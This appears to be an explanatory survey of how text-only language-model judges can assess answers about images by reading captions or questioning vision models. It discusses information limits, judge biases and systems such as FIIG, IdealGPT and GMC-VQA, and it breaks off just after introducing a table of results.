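# Text-only judges that question vision models to check answers about images

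## Judging answers about images with a model that cannot see

A language model used as a judge reads a question and another model's answer, then returns a verdict on that answer. In evaluation, developers combine the verdicts into a benchmark score. In training, each verdict becomes a reward, a number that the other model is trained to increase through reinforcement learning, and a judge used this way is called a reward model. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes the usual case as reward = R(q, r), where q is the user's query and r is the response. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of judges for questions about images, tested three kinds of verdict: scoring one response from 1 to 5, picking the better of two, and ranking a batch.

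The obvious judge for answers about an image is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge's input as the question q, the image v and the response r. A judge that receives the image is a sighted judge. A text judge is a language model that scores or compares answers using only text, so something else has to look at the image. A perception model is any model that looks at the image and reports in words or numbers, such as a captioner, a visual question answering model, an object detector or a text reader.

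### Why anyone would use a text judge

One reason to use text-only judges is that good ones already exist. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, argue that language models are better than vision-language models at understanding text and judging preferences, and they used five text-only reward models to judge answers about images. A vision model wrote one caption per image, and each of the five models read the caption with two candidate answers and voted for one. If at least four chose the same answer and GPT-4o agreed, the pair counted as reliable training data for a new judge that can see images. The paper's benchmark scores are for that new judge, so they are only indirect evidence that the five text-only models judged well.

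Another reason to use a text-only judge is that it needs less computation. A vision-language model turns an image into tokens, the units it processes. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2048 × 1024 phone photograph takes 2,678 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. A text-only judge processes none of these, but the saving shrinks when a perception model has to process the image for the judge, and it may disappear if that model processes the image again for every question.

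The third reason is that a person can read the evidence behind the verdict. A text-only judge decides from a transcript of all the questions and replies available to it when it gives its verdict. If one reply is wrong, a reader with the photograph can find it. A judge that is given the image may also write out its reasons, but those don't show whether it used the image, and there is evidence that such judges often make little use of it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models choose between pairs of answers, once with the image and once without. Having the image improved agreement with human preferences by at most about 4 percentage points. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it, and two of the six models did slightly better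 without the image.

The models did well without the image because they favoured the more informative answer, the one with more explanation and detail, and humans preferred that answer in 68% of the benchmark's pairs. When Zou and colleagues rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to around 55%. The bias was also stronger without the image. A text judge can therefore reach 65% on a well-known benchmark without any visual facts, so a score of that size doesn't prove that its transcript helped.

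### The easy case: a reference answer

Some questions come with an answer already established as correct. Yan and colleagues call judging with such an answer reference-based and write it as reward = R(q, gt, r), where gt stands for "ground truth"; judging without one is reference-free. A reference makes a text judge's task much easier, because whoever wrote it looked at the image, and the judge only has to decide whether two pieces of text agree.

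VisionThink is a vision-language model that starts from a reduced copy of an image and can request a sharper one. Yang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on open questions about pictures, using a language model as the judge. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and VisionThink's answer, but not the image. It is instructed to accept synonyms and paraphrases and to watch for unit conversions. It returns only 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, because Yang and colleagues expected a graded score to cause more misjudgements.

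A language model is useful for judging these answers because fixed rules fail on trivial details. On one chart question with a reference answer of 47, the benchmark's standard scoring code converted "47%" to 0.47 and rejected it, but accepted 46 because it was within the 5% tolerance.

Yang and colleagues report a user study of 1,000 cases in which the judge misclassified none. If those cases were an independent random sample, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.3%. However, they report the result in a single sentence and do not say how they chose the cases or who checked them. They also claim that language models judge more accurately and hallucinate less than vision-language models, but give no figures alongside the claim. When they scaled training up to 130,000 question-answer pairs, they made the judge's task easier by filtering out image descriptions, essays and other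 tasks with no unique answer, so the result covers questions whose answers can be checked against a short reference.

Other groups work similarly. *AdaptVision* (2025) uses the same wording in its judge prompt. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) gives the language model even less to do on one of its benchmarks. The model only copies out the final answer, which the authors then score against the reference. The prompt states that the model does not see the image and must not decide whether the answer is right. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) uses a written "visual truth" as the reference. An author who could see the image accepted between 99.2% and 100% of the judge's labels, depending on which of six models had written the answers. That is encouraging, but the check was not independent.

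Judges still make mistakes when comparing two texts. On the text-only reasoning problems of *VerifyBench*, the best judge was right 95.9% of the time on the standard set and 87.9% on a harder set built from cases where five strong models disagreed. Small models did far worse, and one with a billion parameters scored below 50% on a set where guessing gives 50%. A reference answer does help. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models averaged 79.1% on text tasks with a strong reference answer and the best prompt, compared with 72.3% for the better of two reference-free baselines.

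A judge can also disregard the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by the text provided. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because judges rejected answers that matched a reference contradicting their prior knowledge. GPT-5's accuracy dropped only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the weakness may be disappearing. These were text questions. The conflict should be rarer with photographs, because a model has no prior knowledge of how many people stood at a particular crossing, but it could recur when a picture shows something surprising.

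### The hard case: no reference

Without a reference, the judge has lost the only input that carried visual information. It needs facts about the image from somewhere.

The simplest way to tell a text-only judge about an image is to give it a fixed description, written in advance and without regard to the answer being judged. In early 2024, Chen and colleagues tested this with detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, measuring how well each judge's scores correlated with human scores. When GPT-4V judged from text alone, the description raised the correlation from 0.299 to 0.435. For the three models that were text-only by design, it lowered the correlation: LLaMA2-70b fell from 0.126 to 0.060, Mixtral from 0.151 to 0.054 and GPT-3.5 from 0.223 to 0.154. These declines are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that descriptions significantly improve the judging of language models.

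A perception model writes a conditioned description in a single pass after being given the question or the claim to check. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach as a baseline. A vision model was given the question and described the image, and a text reward model scored the answers from that description. On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of deliberately difficult answer pairs, the baseline chose correctly 43.8% of the time, up from 38.9% with no image information but still below the 50% expected from chance. The paper's best reward model with access to the images reached 59.7%. Both models in the baseline were small, and the vision model scored only 42.9% when it judged the pairs itself, so the result does not show whether the description left too much out or the judge used it poorly.

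An example makes the difficulty easier to see. It is invented. A photograph shows a street with two red cars, someone has asked a model what is going on in it, and the model has answered: "The cyclist beside the red car wears a helmet, and three people wait at the crossing." The text judge has no reference. It has this fixed description:

> Two red cars have stopped near a pedestrian crossing on a city street in daylight. A cyclist is passing, and several people are standing around.

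The description neither contradicts the answer nor confirms it. It does not mention a helmet. "Several people" could be three or six, and they may or may not be waiting to cross. It does not place the cyclist beside either car, and since both cars are red, "the red car" is ambiguous. The judge can guess or decline to decide. A description written for the question "what is going on?" might be no more useful, because that question gives the describer no reason to mention a helmet.

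Suppose the judge can now question a visual question answering model. It first asks where the cyclist is, and the model replies that the cyclist is beside the nearer of the two red cars. It asks whether this cyclist wears a helmet, and the model says yes, a white one. It then asks how many people are at the crossing, and the model says three. The count matches the answer, but the answer also says they are waiting, so the judge asks what each of them is doing. The model replies that two are standing at the kerb and the third has just crossed and is walking away. The judge can now mark the first half of the answer correct and the second half wrong, provided the replies are true and the missing facts can be put into words.

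### Three ways of asking

The exchange above is a question loop, in which each new question may depend on earlier replies, as the last one does on the reply just before it. The judge writes the questions in ordinary language, and only the question-answering model sees the image.

In a second method, a language model writes a visual program, which is code that calls perception models and combines their outputs. For the street photograph, the code might locate the cyclist and the red cars, measure the distances between them, crop the region around the cyclist's head and check it for a helmet, then count the people near the crossing and check whether there are three. The language model chooses all these steps before any model has processed the picture. The code can branch on a result, but only in ways the language model anticipated. A program that counted people but never checked what they were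 doing would have marked the false claim as correct.

In the third method, the judge calls tools as it reasons. Each call is a single request to an outside function, such as crop, detect or read text. VisionThink uses this kind of call, although its model is answering a question, not judging an answer. If the reduced image is too blurred, the model outputs the name of a resizing function and the action "resize" in a fixed format, and receives the image at double the resolution. A text-only judge can't process the sharper image as VisionThink's model can, so its tools must return text or numbers, such as a count, coordinates or the words on a sign. Judges that can process images can also call tools, in which case both the judge and its tools have access to the image.

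| Way of asking | Who chooses the questions | What sees the image | Can a reply change the next question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question loop | The judge, one question at a time | A visual question answering model | Yes |
| Visual program | The language model that writes the code, in advance | The perception models that the code calls | Only through branches already in the code |
| Tool calls | The judge, in the course of its reasoning | The tools, and also the judge if it is sighted | Yes |

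These approaches overlap. A judge's tools can include a visual question answering model, and a judge that calls this model repeatedly is running a question loop.

### Answering a question and verifying an answer

Most systems that ask for visual facts in these ways were built to answer questions about images, which is a different task from checking an existing answer. A verifier can draw its questions from the candidate answer, whereas a system describing the street must first work out which details matter. The example breaks down into atomic claims, each small enough to check with one question: there is a cyclist, the cyclist is beside a red car, the cyclist wears a helmet, and three people wait at the crossing. If every claim must be true, one false claim is enough to reject the answer. With two candidate answers, the judge can concentrate on the points where they differ.

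This head start steers the judge toward what the candidate answer mentions. A judge that only checks the answer's claims will not find out that the photograph also shows an ambulance the answer should have mentioned. The answer's wording can mislead the judge too, since a judge that adopts the phrase "the red car" may never learn that there are two red cars.

Results on answering questions from text apply only partly to judging answers. *CapRL* (2025) trains a captioner by rewarding captions from which a text-only model can answer multiple-choice questions about the image. *CaptionQA* (2025) tests captions in a similar way and states that its text model is not acting as a judge. Good scores in these papers are evidence that text can convey the facts about an image, but they don't show that a model given those facts will judge an answer properly.

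Zou and colleagues found cases where a judge that can see the image answers a question correctly but misjudges other answers to it. In one case, a vision-language model was asked for the name of a park and correctly replied that the image does not reveal it. When the same model judged two answers to that question, it chose one with an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench, over one stating that the name was not visible. Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected text, which raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. In effect, the judge writes its own reference answer, which brings the task close to the easier one of judging with a reference provided.

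## What a follow-up question can recover that one description leaves out

The information gap is the accuracy a judge loses by reading text about an image instead of seeing the image. A better judge can recover some of that accuracy by reading the text more carefully, but not the part lost because the text omits the deciding fact. Information theory also limits how much any text can supply.

### The ceiling on a transcript

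Let X be the image and Y whether the answer is right. The perception model turns the image into an internal encoding Z, the numbers from which it writes its replies, and the judge ends up with a transcript T. Mutual information, written I(Y;X), measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, the judge is one bit short of certainty. A transcript that settles the matter supplies the whole bit, and one with no bearing on it supplies nothing. With the question and the candidate answer given,

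I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

The transcript can't contain more information about whether the answer is right than the encoding does, and the encoding can't contain more than the image. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal never adds information about its source. If the encoding doesn't distinguish a white helmet from the background, no wording of the question can recover it. The model may still reply that the cyclist is wearing a helmet, but only because cyclists usually wear one.

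The inequality rests on the assumption that the judge's questions depend on the image only through earlier replies. A text-only judge normally meets this condition. The condition fails if someone who has seen the photograph writes the questions, because a question like "Is the third person walking away?" hints at what the photograph shows. The candidate answer also comes from a model that saw the image, but the judge has that answer from the start, so the inequality already conditions on it.

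Cropping an image can raise the limit on how much information about Y the transcript can contain. Many vision models shrink a large photograph before encoding it, which leaves a distant cyclist's head only a few pixels wide. Cropping that region from the original and enlarging it makes the model encode those pixels again, so the transcript draws on two encodings, Z₁ and Z₂. The limit becomes I(Y;Z₁,Z₂), which can be higher than I(Y;Z₁) but never higher than I(Y;X). Rephrasing a question does not raise the limit if the model answers from the same encoding.

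### What one reply is worth

A yes/no reply that is always right carries at most one bit of information. If the reply is wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is true, it carries at most 1 − H(0.1) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty left by an error rate of p. H(0.1) is about 0.47, so a 10% error rate lowers the maximum from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits.

The reply reaches that maximum only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If nine in ten claims of this kind are true, the same reply carries about 0.21 bits. A judge that believed every reply would be right 90% of the time, and so would a judge that ignored the replies and accepted every claim.

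### An image with 20 facts

A long description carries far more than 0.53 bits about the image, but few of those bits may be relevant to the claim being checked. Suppose an image has 20 facts and a fixed description contains 6 of them. The judge receives a claim about one fact chosen at random, and half of such claims are true. The judge is right 95% of the time when the description covers the fact, and guesses otherwise. Its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 63.5%.

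The judge can instead ask a perception model one direct question about the claim. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time and the judge always accepts its answer, the judge is also right 90% of the time. The answer is less reliable than a statement in the description, but it always concerns the fact being checked. The fixed description would have to cover 18 of the 20 facts to do as well.

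A single description, with no follow-up question, also reaches 90% if the perception model is given the claim before it starts writing and is as accurate as it was when answering the direct question. The rise from 63.5% to 90% comes entirely from telling the perception model what to look for. An answer with several claims doesn't require a loop of questions either, since the judge can send all the claims together.

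An experiment that compares a question loop only with a fixed description therefore can't show that the back-and-forth helped. It needs a conditioned description as a second baseline.

### When the next question depends on the last reply

Suppose the answer about the street had also stated that the red car's door is open, meaning the car beside the cyclist. The image shows two red cars, but the describer receives only the claim "the red car's door is open" and describes just one of them. If it picks the wrong car half the time, and that car's door has no bearing on the claim, the judge is right 50% of the time in those cases and its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%.

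A judge with a question loop can first ask how many red cars there are. If there are two, it can ask which one is beside the cyclist, and then whether that car's door is open. This restores the 90% if the first two replies are right, but mistakes in them reduce the gain.

A better request would also fix this case. The describer could receive the whole answer instead of one claim cut out of it, or an instruction to cover every car that fits. In principle, a long enough list of questions written in advance can find anything that follow-up questions find, but the list grows quickly. If a judge asks three yes/no questions and chooses each one based on the last reply, there are up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 questions it might ask, and an advance list has to include all of them. For ten questions the number rises to as many as 1,023, and if replies can be any phrase, nobody can write the full list.

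So a loop is worth the extra turns when the judge needs an earlier answer about the picture to choose its next question. How often that happens is an empirical question. Be My Eyes and SeeingEye, two systems in which a text-only model converses with a vision model, provide some measurements of what extra turns add.

### How much real descriptions leave out

The evidence on what descriptions omit comes mostly from tests of answering questions rather than judging answers. *CaptionQA* resembles the 20-fact example, with 657 images and about 50 multiple-choice questions on each. A text-only model answers from one caption, and the vision model that wrote the caption answers the same questions with the image in view, which corresponds to the direct question in the example. GPT-5 got close to 98% right with the image, while the text-only model scored about 9 points lower using GPT-5's captions,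 so GPT-5 could evidently see much of what its captions left out. The drop from images to captions was 9.2 to 16.4 points across the strong proprietary models and 11 to 32.4 points across open models.

The 98% probably overstates GPT-5's performance a little, because the benchmark's makers used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the questions. They accepted a question directly when both models chose the listed answer, and human annotators repaired or discarded the others.

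Longer captions help only up to a point. Increasing the average length from 21 to 317 words raised scores by 33.8 points, but increasing it to 471 words added only 0.35. A list of topics, such as colour or the presence of objects, evidently can't replace the actual question. Giving the captioner such a list lowered scores in 23 of 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average, because models tended to fill it in like a form.

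*Read Before You Use* (2026) replaced images with captions in 245 stored memories that had been sufficient to answer a question. With captions by GPT-4o-mini, 60.8% remained sufficient, and with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B, 67.3% did. In one case, the captions left out that some dates on a whiteboard were crossed out. In another, they didn't identify the seeds a player was holding. A direct question about the dates would probably have revealed that some were crossed out. Asking about the seeds might not have helped, since the model may not have recognised them.

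Fixed descriptions sometimes work about as well as descriptions written with the question in view. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) took 610 questions with images from Brazilian university entrance exams and had GPT-4o describe the images twice, once without the exam question (fixed) and once with the question and its answer options (conditioned). Answering from text alone, DeepSeek-V3 scored 74.1% with the fixed descriptions and 73.9% with the conditioned ones, compared with 66.8% with no description. GPT-4o, also answering from text alone, got about seven more questions right with the fixed descriptions than with the conditioned ones.

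The likely reason is that exam pictures contain few relevant facts and a long description covers most of them. The 20-fact example assumed 30% coverage, and the advantage of knowing the question shrinks as coverage rises. But the conditioned descriptions were about half as long, and eight of the nine small models scored up to 3 points higher with them. Shorter text may help a small model even when it adds no facts.

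A single description can contain most of the information a reasoning problem requires. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gave a text-only reasoning model captions in place of images. With captions from the two larger captioning models, which had 32 and 72 billion parameters, the reasoning model answered over 75% of the questions correctly.

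### Facts nobody asks about and facts that resist words

A judge that bases its questions on the answer will miss things the answer left out, such as an ambulance in the image. A fixed description might mention the ambulance, because its writer looked at the whole image, but it can leave out details needed to check the answer's claims. A judge that starts with a description and then asks questions has a chance of catching both the omissions and those details.

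Missing details can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. In Zou and colleagues' park example, the judge still accepted the invented name when it had a caption, because the caption did not mention whether any name was visible. In another case, the judge used its own answer to the question as a reference. It rejected a correct candidate that described the position of a "No Stop" sign because the reference left the position out. Both judges also had the image, so a judge that has only text is at least as exposed to these errors.

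Some facts are hard to put into words even when the perception model has encoded them, such as the exact shade of a coat, how a curve bends, or how alike two faces are. This information is lost between the encoding Z and the text T. A good question can reduce the loss by asking for a comparison, such as whether one curve is above the other at the right-hand edge, but the judge has to know which comparison matters.

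*CaptionQA* separates captions that describe too little of what the model has seen from captions that lack the information altogether. Moving from very short captions to ordinary ones raised scores by 41 to 56 points on document structure and the text of shopping pages, but by only 6 to 34 points on scenes meant for robots. *CaptionQA* concludes that models need richer visual understanding of those scenes. That explanation seems incomplete for GPT-5, the strongest model. It lost 13.8 points on these scenes when the reader had only its caption, yet it answered nearly all of the benchmark's questions when given both the question and the image. Much of what its captions left out seems to be detail it could see but had no reason to mention.

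### Judging from a description in place of the image

The early baseline for judging is a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which descriptions made the three text-only models score worse. GPT-4V is the more useful case because it also judged with the image.

| What GPT-4V received | Correlation with human scores | Agreement on pairs, ties allowed | Agreement on pairs, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
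| No visual information | 0.299 | 0.491 | 0.868 |
| A written description | 0.435 | 0.544 | 0.878 |
| The image | 0.490 | 0.636 | 0.773 |

Taken at face value, the description recovered about 70% of the gap in scoring and a little over a third of the gap in pairs with ties. In the last column, GPT-4V did better without the image than with it. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits only the best possible judge, because a real judge can use an image badly. But the three rows are not directly comparable, which may also explain the result. The judges without images worked on only 425 of the 8,256 pairs, and GPT-4V returned verdicts on only 355 of those when it had no description. Gemini also agreed with humans more often on this sample without any visual information (0.758) than on the full set with images (0.615), which suggests that the sampled pairs were easier.

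In 2026, Zou and colleagues tested written descriptions on the same benchmark, after correcting errors in the human labels. Their judges saw the image along with the added text, so the experiment shows what different kinds of text add, not how well text replaces an image. GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image alone, 65.8% with a general caption added, and 65.1% with an added reference answer written from the question alone. It scored 75.8% when the added text was made by correcting the two candidate answers against the image.

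Across eight models and two benchmarks, the caption changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction, while the text built from the candidate answers raised it every time, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Producing that text took one extra pass and no loop. The result fits the prediction that text helps most when its writer knows which claims are in dispute. But correcting the candidates also involves some judging, so the gain isn't due to the added facts alone.

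Even with the right facts in writing, the judge often chose the wrong answer. When humans preferred the less informative answer, the corrected text raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. In one failure, the question was what filled a balloon, and one candidate correctly answered that it was a light gas. Although the corrected text was reliable, the judge chose the more detailed answer, which left out what was in the balloon.

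## Language models that question a vision model: FIIG and IdealGPT

In 2023 several groups stopped relying on captions alone and let a text-only language model ask a vision model questions about an image. Two of these systems, FIIG and IdealGPT, are still useful because their papers measured what the questions added. Both systems answer questions about images rather than judge another model's answers, though one of IdealGPT's tests comes close to judging. They ran on models much weaker than current ones, so the differences between settings matter more than the absolute scores.

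### FIIG: three questions and a filter

*Filling the Image Information Gap for VQA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces FIIG, which is built for questions that need outside knowledge as well as the image. Its main test was OK-VQA, which has about 5,000 test questions of this kind. One example in the paper shows a woman on skis and asks what will happen to "the area being stepped over" if it gets cold enough. The caption mentions a woman, skis and snow but not the water she is stepping over, so a model that has only the caption can't work out that the area will freeze.

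FIIG works in three stages:

- **Inquiry.** GPT-3.5 reads the caption and the original question and writes three more questions. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, answers each one from the image.
- **Refinement.** GPT-3.5 rewrites each question and reply as a statement, such as "the woman steps over the water". A small trained network, the filter, then scores how much each statement is likely to help. FIIG keeps those that score at least as high as the original question does by itself.
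- **Answering.** An older GPT-3 model receives the surviving statements, the caption, the question and some worked examples, and writes the answer.

To train the filter, Wang and colleagues gave the language model one piece of information at a time on OK-VQA's training questions and recorded whether its answer earned any credit. The filter learned to predict that result. It also takes the image as input, so a component with access to the image selects what the text-only answering model reads.

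In FIIG, GPT-3.5 writes all three questions at once and is instructed not to mention one question in another, so no reply can change the next question. Wang and colleagues list follow-up questions as future work.

### Useful replies mixed with useless ones

Before building the filter, Wang and colleagues tested whether the raw replies helped on OK-VQA. The language model scored 45.17% with the original question and no extra question-answer pairs, 45.25% with all the pairs added, and 41.31% with one pair added at random. When they tried each pair separately and kept the best result for each question, the score was 63.52%.

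(The baseline is not quite the question alone. A later table gives the same 45.17% for a prompt that also contained BLIP-2's answer to the original question, and 44.86% without that answer.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the questions obtain useful facts, but that the language model can't pick them out from the irrelevant or false ones. The 63.52% is an upper bound, because choosing the best pair requires the true answers, and it also includes answers that were right by luck. If each of three pairs led to a right answer 41.31% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so for about 80% of questions, even if none of the pairs contained a useful fact. Real attempts at the same question are far from independent, so luck may not explain the whole gap, but the extra 18 points don't all come from useful visual information.

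The filter is better evidence because it doesn't use the true answers. In the same set-up, it raised accuracy from 45.25% to 47.63%. So some replies did help, and the gain was about an eighth of the difference between using every pair and using the best one.

A text judge would face the same problem with a long transcript. Asking more questions gives it more facts, but also more statements to misread. FIIG's answering model gained almost nothing until something other than that model removed the bad statements.

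### What the questions add to a good caption

Wang and colleagues then added FIIG's statements to three existing methods that turn an image into text for a language model. PICa supplies a general caption and a list of tags. PromptCap uses a captioner trained to condition its caption on the question. Prophet supplies a general caption and a list of candidate answers from a trained question-answering model, each with a confidence score.

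| Method | OK-VQA accuracy alone | With FIIG's statements | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICa | 49.67% | 53.76% | +4.09 |
| PromptCap | 53.50% | 54.42% | +0.92 |
| Prophet | 57.91% | 59.34% | +1.43 |

The gain is smallest where the captioner already had the question as input. PromptCap alone came within 0.3 points of PICa with FIIG, so one caption written for the question did nearly as well as a general caption plus three questions and a filter. This is what we would expect from the 20-fact example when the captioner can choose details relevant to the question.

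Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the gain is small because PromptCap's captions sound so definite that the language model gives little weight to anything else. The two explanations could both be true, but the second is worrying for a judge because a definite caption can be wrong. PromptCap described one sandwich as chicken. FIIG generated a question about what was in it, BLIP-2's answer was ham, and the final answer was correct.

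The relevance of the added information mattered more than its quantity. Increasing FIIG's questions from three to six raised Prophet's score by only 0.34 points. Replacing FIIG's statements with dense captions, which describe many regions of the image separately, lowered PICa's score from 53.76% to 49.43%, slightly below its score with nothing added. Without the filter, FIIG's gain over Prophet shrank from 1.43 points to 0.12.

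The choice of language model mattered more than any of this. PromptCap originally scored 60.4% with a GPT-3 model that OpenAI later withdrew. Its 53.50% in the table comes from a rerun with another GPT-3 model.

### IdealGPT: asking until the reasoner is confident

In *IdealGPT*, You, Sun and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier systems had to give a final answer even when the replies were not enough to support one. Their system can ask again. Its questioner, ChatGPT, reads the main question, a short caption and any answer options, then writes several sub-questions. The answerer, BLIP-2 in the main experiments, replies to each one from the image. The reasoner, ChatGPT with a different prompt, reads the caption and the whole exchange, writes an analysis, and gives either an answer or the words "We are not sure".

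Those words start another round, in which the questioner also receives the earlier questions and replies and the reasoner's analysis of why they were insufficient. The loop stops when the reasoner gives a definite answer, or after four rounds. In one example, the reasoner had to decide whether two people were dating. The first round established who they were and that they were watching something, which wasn't enough to decide. In the second, the questioner asked about their expressions and body language. BLIP-2 described sad faces and distant postures, and the reasoner then gave a confident answer.

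IdealGPT scored 50.7% on 5,000 questions from VCR, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense about a scene. Guessing gives 25%. Two vision-language models that answered directly, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, scored 40.6% and 28.3%, and the best model trained on the task scored 84.0%. BLIP-2 could not follow the instructions well enough to attempt the test alone. The IdealGPT paper does not report a score for ChatGPT with only the caption and the options, so it's unclear how much of the 50.7% depends on asking questions.

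IdealGPT measured the effect of additional rounds on 500 VCR questions. Accuracy was 49.2% with one round, 53.2% with up to two and 55.8% with up to four. The reasoner usually stopped early, after 1.8 rounds on average. This is some of the best early evidence that a loop helps, but it has two weaknesses. The sample seems to have been unusually easy, since the same four-round system scored 50.7% on the larger set. More rounds also mean more questions, and the paper didn't compare the loop with a system that asked the same number all at once. FIIG gained little from doubling its questions, which suggests that asking more questions doesn't help much by itself, although that was a different test.

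A worse initial caption lowered accuracy as much as the extra rounds of questions raised it. When You and colleagues replaced BLIP-2's captions with MiniGPT-4's, which were longer but contained more invented details, accuracy on the 500 questions fell from 55.8% to 48.4%. The questioner and the reasoner both read the caption, and the later questions did not make up for its errors.

The stopping rule has a similar weakness. It relies on the reasoner's stated confidence, which a false reply can raise. The rule is therefore more useful when the reasoner can tell that a fact is missing than when it has been given a wrong one.

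### A test that is close to judging

In SNLI-VE, a model must decide whether an image entails a sentence, contradicts it, or does neither, which the dataset labels "neutral". A judge checking an atomic claim makes almost the same decision. It should accept entailed claims, reject contradicted ones, and notice when the image neither supports nor contradicts a claim. The main difference is that SNLI-VE's sentences come from an existing dataset of text pairs, so they may not resemble the mistakes models make when describing images.

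IdealGPT scored 55.3% on 5,000 of these items, compared with 40.3% for LLaVA, 35.1% for MiniGPT-4 and 33.3% for guessing. OFA, a vision-language model trained on the task, scored 91.0%. MiniGPT-4 scored near chance because it answered "entailment" almost every time, so as a judge it would have accepted nearly every claim.

IdealGPT's mistakes were more evenly spread, but it did worst on neutral sentences. It was right on 56.7% of entailed sentences and beat a supervised model's 71.0% on contradicted ones. Since the three classes are almost equal in size, its overall score of 55.3% leaves at most about 38% for neutral sentences, barely above chance. Neutral sentences correspond to a common error in answers about images, a plausible detail that the image does not show, such as the invented park name that Zou and colleagues' judge accepted. A judge built this way would still reject such details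 if IdealGPT mostly mistook neutral sentences for contradicted ones, but would accept them if it mistook them for entailed ones. The accuracy figures don't show which mistake was more common.

### When asking makes the answer worse

In *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023) measured the harm an extra question can do. BLIP-2 first answered a question about an image. A language model, or BLIP-2 itself, then wrote one simpler sub-question. BLIP-2 answered the sub-question, then answered the original question again with that exchange in its prompt. These results therefore concern a model that could see the image throughout.

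Khan and colleagues found that when the larger BLIP-2 questioned itself on OK-VQA, it corrected 13.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled 25.1% of its right ones. About 60% of its answers were wrong at the start, so out of 1,000 questions it would correct roughly 80 answers and spoil roughly 100, lowering accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

Their remedy was to ask a sub-question only when BLIP-2 assigned its first answer a probability below a threshold. On OK-VQA, reconsidering the 24% of questions with the least confident answers turned the loss into a gain, from 39.8% to 41.5%. Khan and colleagues reported gains on all eight of their datasets, but they used the threshold that turned out to work best. In practice, someone would have to set the threshold on other data, and the gain would probably be smaller.

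On one radiology dataset the gain was about 25 points, but little of it came from choosing which questions to reconsider. BLIP-2 started at 5.1%, and the best threshold selected 99% of the questions.

A text judge could use the same rule by reaching a provisional verdict from a description and asking questions only if it was unsure. Its first verdict would rest on weaker evidence than BLIP-2's first answer, because the judge would have only the description and not the image.

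Two of Khan and colleagues' other results show that a score can rise without the judge getting new information from the image. In one experiment, people wrote the sub-questions. The larger BLIP-2 rose from 79.1% to 83.9% when it answered these questions itself, and to 84.1% when the prompt contained the questions without answers. A text-only model rose from 63.8% to 75.2% with the questions alone. The questions probably leaked information, as mentioned earlier, because the people who wrote them knew what was in the pictures.

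The other result comes from Winoground, a benchmark of easily confused captions. Khan and colleagues turned it into yes/no questions about whether a caption describes an image, a task close to judging. BLIP-2 scored 46.5%, below chance, and sub-questions from a very small language model raised its score to 68.6%, even though many of them were gibberish. Sub-questions from the largest language model were far better formed but added less than 0.1 points. The improvement therefore did not come from relevant visual facts. An evaluation of a text judge that asks questions should include a control with irrelevant questions, to see whether they also raise its score.

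Later work looked at the questions themselves. In *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V grade sub-questions on whether they avoided repetition, were relevant, and could be answered from the image or common knowledge. LLaVA-1.5 scored between 37 and 44 out of 100 on the three criteria, and InternVL-Chat-V1.5, a stronger vision-language model, scored between 73 and 82. Models sometimes got the final answer right after asking useless questions, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a judge asks questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to decide whether a question needed breaking down. *VisDoT* (2026) instead has a single vision-language model write its questions in a fixed order, with those about what is visible before those about logic.

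### Asking about one region at a time

IdealGPT's answerer always processed the whole image, even when the question concerned a small part of it. *Grounded Multi-modal Conversation for Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (Zarei, Akkasi and Komeili, 2025) presented GMC-VQA, which first uses an object detector to find the regions a question refers to. It then holds one conversation about each region and one about the whole image. A language model reads all the conversations and either answers the question or starts another round. In one photograph of two baseball players, GMC-VQA correctly read the number on a black shirt as 28, while IdealGPT gave 25.

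With the best vision model for each system, GMC-VQA scored 61.8% against IdealGPT's 59.7% on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs. It scored 51.85% against 50.25% on OK-VQA, and 33.9% against 30% on ST-VQA, which asks about text in scenes. With Mixtral and Llama 2 as the language models, however, GMC-VQA lost by 2 to 3 points on OK-VQA. Zarei and colleagues include these losses in their table but write that their system won with every language model they tried.

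They also ran a test that helps explain the gain. They moved the edges of each region at random, by up to 80% of its width or height, and changed nothing else in the system. The table gives the results, all with InstructBLIP as the vision model.

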